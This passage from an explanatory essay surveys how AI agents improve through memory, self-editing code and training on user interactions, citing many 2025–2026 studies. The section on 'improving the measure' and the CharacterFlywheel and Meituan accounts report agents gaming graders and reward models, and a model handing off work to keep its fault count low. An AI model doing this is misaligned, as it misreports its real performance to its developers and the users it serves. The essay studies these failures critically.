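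The coding results probably make dialogue look worse than it is. After the first turn, the models no longer had access to the question, so some of the programs may have failed because they had drifted from what the tests required. In an ordinary conversation, the question remains available. Users also supply facts that a prompt like "improve it" lacks, as the programmer did with her date format.

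"Elaborate" supplied no facts either, and accuracy still rose, presumably because each turn gave the model room to work through more steps. This is the best evidence that dialogue alone can improve an answer, sometimes greatly. But nothing carried over from the twelfth turn on one problem to the first turn on the next, where Llama would start again at 6.9 percent. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that dialogue makes the model better at improving.

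### What survives the end of a session

Software can save the programmer's date format in several forms. A saved memory is a short note, such as "writes dates day first", which the software adds to later conversations when it seems relevant. A skill file is longer and explains how to do a certain kind of task, often with code that the agent can run. The agent or its owner can also revise the instructions that the agent receives at the start of every session.

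An agent can work better when it restarts regularly with a few good notes than when it runs in one long session. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an online overview of the field, describes how AutoGPT, an autonomous agent from 2023, kept filling its context with its own output until it was rereading old plans and redoing finished work. A later technique, the "ralph loop", starts every round in an empty session and carries forward only two plain files, a plan and a list of lessons.

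Saving a fact is much easier than using it at the right moment. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tested six memory systems on 125 tasks. When a question asked for a stored fact directly, recall was as high as 100 percent. When the fact mattered only by implication, none of the six applied it more than 14.4 percent of the time, and a simple search over the raw conversations did slightly better, at 16 percent. For example, a user might mention a peanut allergy in March and ask for a satay recipe in June. Memory systems generally look for notes that resemble the request, so they can miss the allergy note because it has little in common with a recipe request.

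### Agents that learn lessons from their own work

Memory can also hold lessons about how to do a task. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built such a memory for agents that browse websites and fix software bugs. When a task arrives, the software searches the memory for lessons from similar tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions. After the agent attempts the task, a language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the right answer. In another call, the model writes down what worked, or what to avoid next time, as an item with a title, a one-sentence description and the reasoning behind it. The software adds the new items to the memory before the next task begins.

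On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on shopping, forum and coding websites, this raised the success rate of the model Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5 to 48.8 percent and cut the average number of steps from 9.7 to 8.3. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix reported problems in real software, the rate rose from 34.2 to 38.8 percent. Using lessons from failures as well as successes, rather than successes alone, raised the rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5 to 49.7 percent. The judge didn't need to be very accurate. It was right 72.7 percent of the time, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 percent led to similar results.

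In one experiment that bears on the loop gain, Ouyang and colleagues had the agent attempt each shopping task five times and compare the attempts before writing its lessons. With ReasoningBank, this extra experience raised the success rate of a single attempt by 3.3 points, compared with 0.6 and 1.1 points for two older memory methods. Better notes therefore made further experience more valuable, as a compounding loop requires. Ouyang and colleagues correctly call this a positive feedback loop, but such a loop can have a gain well below 1. They report success over a whole stream of tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether later lessons added more than earlier ones.

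An agent can also lose useful information when it rewrites its memory. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier method in which a model rewrote all its notes after each task. At step 60 the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it achieved without notes.

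Their own system, ACE, updates its notes in small pieces instead of rewriting them all at once. One call to the model attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into short, separate entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the existing notes and removes near-duplicates. Each entry carries a count of how often it has helped or misled the agent. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated email and other apps, ACE raised the average score of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 57.2 percent, using signals such as whether the agent's code had run instead of an answer key. On a task of labelling terms in financial documents, adapting the notes with ACE cost $2.90 and took about an hour and a half, compared with $17.70 and 18 hours for the method that had collapsed.

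On the same financial task, the agent's accuracy rose from 70.7 to 76.7 percent when it had correct answers to learn from as it worked. Without them, it fell from 70.7 to 67.3 percent, because the system had no way to identify which of its lessons were wrong. On a second financial task, which involved calculation, the agent still gained 11 points without the answers. A user's approval could substitute for correct answers only to the extent that it reflected whether an answer was right.

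*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), a successor to ACE, works on the method of note-taking itself. One agent revises the skill file that another agent follows to build contexts. The system needed 4.8 times fewer practice attempts than ACE to reach a higher training accuracy, and its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. This improves the process of improvement, but the comparison is with a process that people designed. It doesn't show whether an improved skill was any better at finding the next improvement.

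### Memory compared with a plain transcript

An agent's scores can rise over a series of tasks for reasons unrelated to its memory system, such as having more text to work from. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends comparing an agent that uses a memory system with one that receives its full history and one that searches a fixed library. If the agent with the full history does just as well, selecting and organising notes did not improve the scores.

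Many memory systems do badly when compared with keeping the plain conversation history. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of memory and with the plain history. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, keeping recent history in the context beat several purpose-built systems. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the best system captured only about a quarter of the available learning. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 memory methods and also found long contexts highly competitive. Memory helped most when tasks were hard or the current context was insufficient.

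*SCLATE* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence. It ran ten models through 30 simulated workdays, and for every model, each configuration with memory beat the same agent software without it. This is consistent with the other results, because the comparison was with no memory at all. Saving experience helps, but an elaborate way of saving it is often little better than keeping the transcript. However, a heavy user will eventually produce more history than fits in the context window, and some of it will have to be left out.

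*Always-On Agents* describes a study in which a model repeatedly condensed its notes. The notes helped at first, then helped less, and finally made the agent perform worse than it would have with no memory. The harm grew with the amount of rewriting and didn't come from any one bad note. A loop like this doesn't compound, because further rounds eventually make the agent worse. ACE's separate entries guard against a sudden collapse, but it would take a longer trial to show whether they also prevent slow decay over months of real use.

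### Agents that rewrite their own software

Notes leave the program around the model as it was. Some agents can edit that program too. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. For real software such proofs are practically impossible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. (Jenny Zhang, who led this work, is not the Qizheng Zhang who led the work on ACE.)

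The system begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent examines its own record on a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
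3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and then a larger set if it passes this first stage.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in the test, up from 20 percent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Mundane changes let the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a particular piece of text, and make several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. Keeping the weaker agents helped, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and required substantial fees for access to the model.

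To test whether the agent had become better at improving itself, and not only at coding, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. That version improved early on and then tapered off, while the full system kept improving, so the modified agents seem to have been better at making modifications. This is not very surprising, because rewriting a coding agent is itself a coding task. An agent that got better at writing poetry in this way would be no better at editing its own code. Some parts of the system also never changed, including the rule for choosing which agents to modify.

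Several successors have tried to improve the search. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-agent, which modifies its tools while working on a problem. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also led by Jenny Zhang, made the improvement procedure itself editable. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself.

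The new design matched the older one at coding and also worked in other fields, such as predicting which research papers a conference would accept. To measure skill at improving separately from skill at the task, the team then moved evolved agents into a field they hadn't seen, grading Olympiad mathematics solutions. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to produce better graders and could not change itself during that time. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the figures are medians of five runs.

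| What the new run inherited | Gain in test score after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The evolved task agent only | 0.10 |
| The evolved meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier runs, its code had gained a log of scores across generations and a memory of why particular changes had failed, and both also helped with grading mathematics. People had adapted the original Darwin Gödel Machine by hand to the same earlier fields, but its agents showed no gain when transferred to grading mathematics.

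So an agent can get better at improving, and the skill can carry over to a new kind of task. But the starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and part of the 0.63 came from fixing that.

The advantage also faded in a further experiment, where agents kept modifying themselves for up to 200 rounds. Those that started from an evolved hyperagent reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. If the early gains had compounded, the gap should have widened, but the agents that started from scratch nearly caught up. Zhang and colleagues point out that progress gets harder at higher scores, which may have hidden an advantage. Five runs were also too few to detect a small one. They say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

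### Improving the measure instead of the work

All of these systems depend on some measure of success, which can differ from what people want. Suppose a company's AI support agent keeps notes on which replies lead customers to close their tickets. Customers close tickets when they have solved the problem, but some also do so when they have given up. The agent might note that long, technical replies close tickets quickly, send more of them, and see more tickets close, which would seem to confirm the lesson. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, where feedback during deployment pushes a system towards a proxy in ways that harm the real goal, without changing the system's weights.

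Agents under pressure to raise a score do exploit it in this way. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes several 2026 benchmarks on which agents exploited weaknesses in the grading, and reports that stronger models did so more often and more subtly. If that pattern holds in ordinary use, the measured gain from a loop will overstate the real gain, and the gap will grow as the agent improves. The hyperagent experiments kept their test tasks hidden from the agents, which prevents copying but, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't stop an agent from gaming the score it trains on. In ordinary use there is no hidden test unless the developer builds one, so the only score comes from whatever feedback users happen to leave.

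### The frozen-model ceiling

Even with perfect feedback, these loops should level off. If the weights never change, some best possible software must exist for the model, and each good edit leaves less room for improvement. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the best software would let a model solve 70 percent of a set of tasks, that it solves 20 percent now, and that each round of editing closes half the remaining gap. The score rises to 45 percent, then 57.5, then about 64. The model that proposes the edits is also frozen, so its proposals improve only as much as its tools and notes allow. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits the Darwin Gödel Machine, and suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training script.

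The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish where the ceiling is. Both self-editing systems write their code in Python, which can express any program a computer can run, including one that trains a better model. They are limited by the code that a frozen model can find and write. The ceiling also moves as people use the system, because users' corrections, company documents and test results add facts that the weights never contained. The agent can then do better on any task where missing those facts held it back. A thousand notes about how one company's software behaves could matter much more than a single date format, though mostly to that company.

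Software improvements can also remain useful when the model is replaced. When the team put Claude 3.7 Sonnet inside the best agent from the SWE-bench run, it solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 19 percent inside the original agent. The same software had added only 30 points for the model it evolved with, and it added 10 for o3-mini. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a similar result for LIFE-HARNESS, whose agent software evolved around a very small model and then helped seventeen others without retraining. A developer that releases a stronger model can therefore start with software that already works, and the limit on what the system can achieve rises.

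How much of the old gain remains is less certain. HarnessX, another system in the same overview, improved results by an average of 14.5 percent across five benchmarks, with the largest gains where the model had been weakest. This suggests that some agent software makes up for faults that the next model won't have. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests otherwise, but the original agent in that comparison was deliberately simple, which left a lot of room for improvement.

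The ceiling disappears if the gains can move into the weights. An agent with good software solves problems that the bare model can't, and a developer can train a model on records of those solutions. The next round of software then starts from a better model. SIA, also in the overview, uses a single loop that chooses between rewriting the agent software and training the model. On a Chinese legal-classification task, software changes alone stalled at 50 percent, and training the weights as well raised the score to 70 percent. SIA's developers measured this on the same tasks that the loop had optimised, with one fixed verifier, so some of the extra 20 points may not carry over to new cases. The result is still some evidence that training the weights can lift the ceiling. Whether the gains from such a loop could compound would depend on how much a model improves from training on records of its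 predecessor's work.

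## Training the next model on what users did with the last one

Retraining on records of use could raise the limit that a frozen model places on improvement, but a user's correction has to go through several steps before it can affect the next model's weights.

### From one conversation to the next release

Suppose the programmer asks for a function that reads invoices. The model's first version fails on refunds, she explains the problem, and the second version passes her tests, so she keeps it. The service logs the exchange, and the model's developer collects it along with millions of others. The developer removes personal details, duplicates and records that look unreliable, then trains the next model on the rest. After testing, it releases that model, and people create new records by using it.

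Her function can also reach a training set through the web. If she posts it on a code-sharing site, any developer that scrapes the site can use it, including competitors of the company whose model wrote it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-3.5 as an example. OpenAI trained it on web data that already included text people had written with GPT-3 and chosen to publish. Nobody has to plan this loop, and people partly filter the data by choosing what to post.

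A record can contain several kinds of evidence about whether the model did well. A rating takes one click, but it doesn't show which part of the answer was good or bad. A written correction does, though it may be unclear how widely it applies. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message may imply several changes that suit different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. The correction "Put the day first", for example, is right for the programmer's office but not for most American ones. An accepted edit shows that she was willing to keep the code, but she may not have read it. A task outcome, such as a passed test or a completed refund, comes closest to a verifier, but the developer often can't see it.

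Corrections are much more common than praise. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a model to classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5 percent of messages tried the same request again with some feedback, and only 1.25 percent expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, the share of repeat attempts with feedback was 83 percent. People apparently point out problems while they still want an answer and leave once they have it.

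Developers' terms also limit which logs they can use. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that people with personal Claude accounts could choose whether to let it train models on their new chats and coding sessions, and that if they agreed, it would keep the data for up to five years. The change did not cover business accounts or companies that build on Claude through its API. OpenAI stopped training on API data by default in March 2023. It could still train on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user switched this off, an option it added that April. Under terms like these, much of the most valuable professional work is not available for training unless a customer agrees to share it.

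### Five generations of a planning model

Corrêa and colleagues tested a simplified version of the whole loop using Qwen3 4B, a small model with four billion parameters, on three kinds of planning problem. In Blocksworld the model rearranges stacks of blocks, in Rovers it schedules robots exploring Mars, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes around a grid without trapping them in corners. Each domain had 1,000 tasks of varying difficulty, and the team trained a separate model for each.

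In every generation, the current model attempted all 1,000 tasks. The team checked each plan exactly with VAL, a program used in planning competitions, and discarded those that failed. They added the valid plans, with the reasoning that led to them, to those from earlier generations. When a task had several solutions, they kept the one with the shortest plan. They then trained the next generation on the resulting collection. The table gives the average number of tasks solved over three runs.

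| | Base model | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52 | 110 | 132 | 149 | 142 | 154 |
| Rovers | 41 | 131 | 201 | 207 | 192 | 206 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 58 | 73 | 80 | 94 | 97 |
| Blocksworld, unfiltered | 52 | 71 | 82 | 84 | 84 | 79 |

Over five generations, the number of solved tasks rose by 196 percent in both Blocksworld and Sokoban and by 401 percent in Rovers. Training on solutions to easy tasks helped later models solve harder ones, and they also found longer plans. The base model's Blocksworld plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

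The last row of the table shows a version trained on the model's outputs whether or not they were valid. It still improved at first, which Corrêa and colleagues attribute to a better grasp of the required notation and instructions. About a third of the first generation's gain in Blocksworld may therefore have had little to do with planning. But selection mattered far more than quantity. The filtered version ended up solving almost twice as many tasks, although its last training run used 356 examples and the unfiltered version's used 4,017.

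The gains slowed after the third generation. In Rovers, the first round of training added 90 solved tasks, the second 70 and the third 6. If the gains had compounded, each round would have added more than the last. The final models still failed on roughly 80 to 90 percent of the tasks, so the slowdown wasn't caused by a lack of unsolved problems, although the remaining ones were presumably harder. The team ran the loop for up to ten generations and saw smaller improvements after the fifth.

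The process was less recursive than the main text suggests. It describes each generation as a further-trained version of the last, but according to the appendix, every training run started again from the original Qwen3 4B. Each improved model therefore contributed only a better set of examples to the next run, and the model trained on them was no better at learning than in earlier runs.

### Why keeping only valid answers is reinforcement learning

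No one in this experiment wrote a reward signal, but Corrêa and colleagues prove that training only on valid outputs is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. The argument is short. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives output y in response to prompt x, and let the reward R be 1 if the output is valid and 0 if it isn't. REINFORCE changes the weights in the direction that increases the expected reward, which it estimates from N sampled outputs:

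REINFORCE step = (1/N) × the sum, over all N outputs, of R × ∇ log π(y | x)

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the change to the weights that most quickly makes output y more probable. Invalid outputs have R = 0, so they drop out of the sum. If V of the outputs are valid, what remains is:

REINFORCE step = (V/N) × the average, over the valid outputs, of ∇ log π(y | x)

Ordinary training on a set of examples makes those examples more probable by moving the weights along exactly this average. The two methods therefore push the weights in the same direction and differ only in the size of the step, by a factor of V/N. When the base model solved 52 of 1,000 Blocksworld tasks, V/N was 0.052. A developer could cancel that factor by adjusting the learning rate, which controls the step size.

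The experiment also reused outputs from earlier generations. A second proof shows that each reused output is weighted by the ratio of its probability under the older model to its probability under the current one. If the older model often found a solution that the current one rarely finds, that solution gets a large weight, and training makes the current model more likely to produce it again.

The equivalence holds for the direction of a single training step. Real training takes many steps over the same examples, and by the end the model would no longer produce those examples with the same probabilities. Keeping the shortest plan also adds a preference among valid answers, which a yes-or-no reward doesn't have. Even so, in practice, whoever decides which outputs are kept is setting the reward, whether they mean to or not.

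### The reward nobody specified

Corrêa and colleagues regard this as a serious safety risk. If users select the training data, the reward is whatever made them keep or publish an output. This could push the weights in the opposite direction from the model's safety training, and biases in the selection could accumulate over generations. For example, if people enjoy posting answers in which a chatbot ignores its restrictions, training a later model on those posts will reinforce that behavior.

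The proof shows that such a reward exists but not what it rewards. VAL checks plans and doesn't favor rule-breaking, so the experiment couldn't reveal a conflict with safety training. Developers also filter scraped text and add their own safety training. But a filter only removes what someone thought to look for, and a company may not know why millions of people kept some answers and abandoned others.

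### Can users replace an exact checker?

Memorisation can't explain most of the early gain in the planning experiment, even though the models were tested on the same tasks they were trained on. The first generation had seen solutions to about 52 Blocksworld tasks and solved 110, so at least half of its successes were on tasks whose solutions it had not seen. The fifth generation had trained on solutions to as many as 356 tasks and solved only 154. Recall may still have raised the later scores somewhat, and testing on unseen tasks would have shown by how much.

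It is harder to judge how much the results depend on the model's small size. The fifth-generation model solved only 38 Blocksworld tasks in all three runs, so much of its success was still luck, and a small model with this much room to improve may gain more from its own correct answers than a leading model would. Companies already train their largest models by reinforcement learning on problems with automatic checkers, so users' selections might add little if they taught the same skills.

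The most important simplification was VAL itself, which stood in for users and never made a mistake. Corrêa and colleagues argue that real users also select for correct answers. People are more inclined to share a travel plan or a solved problem if it is correct, and a programmer is more likely to put code into her project if it works, especially if it is also simple. This is plausible for code, which fails visibly, but less convincing for a medical answer that the user can't judge. People also share answers because they find them funny or agree with them.

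Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how much the choice of judge matters, using simulated users and models even smaller than Qwen3 4B. The models did shopping or customer-service tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge knew the true outcome. Another was a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction. An early version of this second judge mistook disappointed shoppers' polite remarks for approval, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this version, four of five models stayed close to the results achieved with the judge that knew the true outcome for two weeks, then declined because clear verdicts were scarce.

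In the customer-service tasks, the simulated customers saw only the conversation and not the database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had really changed their booking. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, models with more failures among their lessons tended to finish worse (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Real people may behave differently from simulated ones, but no method of reading reactions can recover something the user didn't know, so user selection can come close to VAL only where users can see the result.

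### Learning from conversations

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, using real users' conversations from WildChat. They built pairs of better and worse answers in two ways. When a user's follow-up message gave useful feedback on an unsatisfactory answer, the model used it to rewrite the answer, and the rewrite counted as the better one. For each request without useful feedback, the model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model ranked them using a "persona", a summary of the user's tastes drawn from earlier conversations. Training then made the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

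A judge model compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's original replies on conversations held back from training. The original Llama won 32.5 percent of these comparisons overall. Training on rewrites guided by feedback raised this to 52.0 percent, and training on persona-based rankings raised it to 51.3 percent. The win rate for personalisation rose more, from 38.2 percent to as much as 62.5 percent when the model also received a persona while answering. In a human study, ten participants preferred the trained models to the original Llama nearly three-quarters of the time.

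But the baselines also did well. A model trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback won 46.3 percent, and one trained with a generic reward model won 47.9 percent. So roughly 14 points of the feedback method's 20-point gain came from extra training on real requests, and about 6 from the feedback itself. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of following instructions, the model trained with persona-based rewards scored 77.9 percent and the one trained with generic rewards scored 77.0, so information about individual users helped mainly with serving those users.

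Jin and colleagues also reported that the average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. The training covered only mathematics, yet scores in science and general knowledge rose as well. This result matters most to whether a feedback loop with users can make a model more capable and not just more agreeable, but the users were simulated. The team took 10,000 wrong solutions in which human annotators had marked the faulty steps, and generated complaints such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Because every solution was known to be wrong, these complaints were much more reliable than real users' complaints would be.

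In the conversations, the team replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's words, but kept the users' messages. A complaint that ChatGPT's answer was too short might therefore follow a long answer from Llama. These mismatches may partly explain why filtering mattered so much. The feedback method gained 23.4 points in the comparisons with users' preferences when a reward model removed poor rewrites, but only 2.5 points without it. Drawing the same amount of data from 1,268 users instead of 10 also helped.

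*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) avoids the separate reward model. It compares a model's original answer with the one the model would have given after seeing the user's next message, and trains the model towards the second. Training on WildChat conversations improved instruction-following without weakening other abilities. Like the Meta study, it used a fixed collection of old conversations. Nobody released the improved model to the same users and collected what they did next, so neither study shows whether a second round would have gained more than the first. Jin and colleagues expect "major gains" from a live loop but didn't run one.

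### A company assistant with 495 complaints

NVIDIA did collect feedback from a system in use. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal assistant available to more than 30,000 employees, about 800 of whom used it in a typical week. One model routes each question to one of seven specialised components, such as those for company policies or holidays. Another rephrases the question for a document search, and further steps find the documents and write the answer. In its first three months, the assistant received 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings. It handled around 2,000 queries a week, so users rated roughly one query in twenty.

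Staff had to work out which component had failed, because the ratings didn't show it. They attributed 26 of the 495 complaints to routing, as when a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. They checked 250 of the complaints for rephrasing errors, found ten, and estimated that such errors accounted for 3.2 percent of all complaints. The remaining 91.5 percent had other causes, which were not addressed in this round of fixes.

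For routing, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a few hundred examples, 32 of them corrected mistakes. It matched the 96 percent accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter model it replaced and answered in 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. For rephrasing, they chose four of the ten errors and had a much larger model generate 5,000 similar examples. A small model trained on these scored 77.5 percent, compared with 73.8 for the old one, but the test examples came from the same synthetic set.

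These changes saved money and time, and employees presumably welcomed faster answers. But they were a modest step in a self-improving loop. Three months of use by a large company produced a few dozen usable corrections, and extracting them required skilled people, whom the improved assistant couldn't replace. NVIDIA's privacy rules also restricted storing complete questions and answers. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that participation was low and that manual analysis was a bottleneck.

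### Loops with millions of users

Much larger deployments have run for many rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested each of the eight versions that followed the public launch in July 2024 by giving it to a random group of users for a week and comparing them with users of the existing version. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4 percent in depth (how much they did when they used them).

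The gains didn't obviously shrink over time, since the largest rise in breadth came from version 14. In one comparison, training on prompts from the latest model's conversations produced 10.6 percent more depth than training on prompts from older versions. When a model changes how people talk to it, the next model therefore needs new conversations to train on, which users produce once the current one is released.

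However, users contributed less to the training than the scale suggests. Trained annotators supplied the main reward signal because Nie and colleagues found user behaviour too noisy. They used only two of the user signals they tried, a thumbs-up and whether the person continued the conversation, and only to help select training examples. Meta also added features such as image generation over the same period, so the steady gains don't show that one improvement caused the next.

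Version 12's replies beat the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons scored by a reward model trained on user conversations. That was well above the usual range, but depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. The model had learned to raise its reward model score without engaging users more. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning. Engagement is also a poor measure of capability. Version 7 scored 50.5 percent on a test of difficult mathematics and 66.6 percent on a programming test, while the Llama model it was built from scored 68.0 and 86.0 percent. Those losses predate the public launch, so public users didn't cause them, but they show that a model can get better at holding people's attention while getting worse at the skills that would help build its successor.

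*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the food-delivery company Meituan used a training loop to make a model more competent at customer service. The company trained a 31-billion-parameter model to take over this work from GPT-5.4 in seven markets. The model first trained on records of the existing service, then on its own failures over five rounds. In each round, an outside frontier model inspected its conversations, determined whether the smaller model or another component was at fault, found the first wrong decision and wrote a correction. The smaller model then trained on that decision, with a teacher that was a copy of itself that was given the correction. A person approved every release.

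Over the five rounds, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42 to 1.97 percent, compared with 4.60 percent for GPT-5.4. User satisfaction went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it, though the final difference could easily be due to chance. Replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost of serving each order by 70.5 percent. Engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions, so the trend can't be attributed entirely to the model.

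The training method was easy to get wrong. The last round had only 280 repairs to learn from. When the team trained the model to imitate them, it issued tool calls without stopping. Training it instead to prefer the repairs to its original mistakes made it pass customers to human staff immediately, and it completed only 15.1 percent of simulated cases correctly. Those conversations contained very few faults because the model did so little in them.

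Meituan's customer-service agent gained 1.1 points on a combined score for competence and freedom from faults in the first round of training, then 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 in the next four. These gains are small and have no error margins, but they don't suggest growing returns. There is reason to expect shrinking ones, because a model that learns from its failures has fewer left to learn from as it improves, unless customers or the company start giving it harder work. The training also didn't improve the inspector, the system that found the agent's errors and wrote its lessons. Jiang and colleagues deliberately kept the model out of that role because a model that diagnosed its own mistakes might reinforce them.

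## Updating a deployed model continuously from its use

Meituan's customer-service agent could learn from a mistake only when the company ran its next round of training. A developer could instead update a model's weights every few hours while people keep using it, so that one day's use improves the next day's answers. For this to work over months, the updates must add new skills without erasing old ones, a problem researchers call continual learning.

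### Many copies, one model

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never held the instrument. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools for his podcast. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after he had corrected about four paragraphs, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

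Patel thinks that without this limit, a model might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even if nobody found a better algorithm and no model designed its own successor. A person who spends a year in a job gets better at that job, but copies of a model could spend the year in thousands of different jobs and combine what they learned. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In a later essay, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a version he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents do their jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind", a central model that trains on it in batches. A better central model would be worth deploying in more jobs, which would supply more experience.

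Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the best human-written data is running out, and that any fixed method of generating synthetic data will fall behind as the model trained on it improves. Experience can keep up, because a stronger agent does different things and sees new results. Their example is AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics that started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. They want agents to learn from "streams" of experience that last for months or years, with rewards based on the consequences of their actions. On this view, users are most valuable when they report what happened. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it can hold back an agent whose ideas are better than his own, while a person who eats the cake and reports how it tasted supplies what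 Silver and Sutton call a "grounded" reward.

AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can surpass human data, but it had an exact checker that could check any number of attempts. An agent that prepares tax returns might wait a year to learn whether a return passed an audit. Patel and the two researchers were also describing systems that did not yet exist. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December, he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, with partial versions arriving sooner.

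As of late 2026, no leading developer appears to have announced a general-purpose model whose weights are continuously updated from live use. The best-documented examples are narrower and come from Cursor, which makes a code editor.

### How Cursor trains on its users' edits

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a great deal of data on what people accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

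0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25 percent, so training on the reward teaches the model to make a suggestion above that threshold and otherwise to show nothing.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. Programmers presumably liked being interrupted less, but these figures are weak evidence that the model got better at writing code.

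In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, one cycle takes about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the model.
2. Software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals.
3. The training algorithm adjusts all of the model's weights.
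4. The new version takes a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users, and their responses start the next cycle.

Cursor measured the gains with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. These figures come from the company itself and are totals, so they don't show whether later updates added more than earlier ones.

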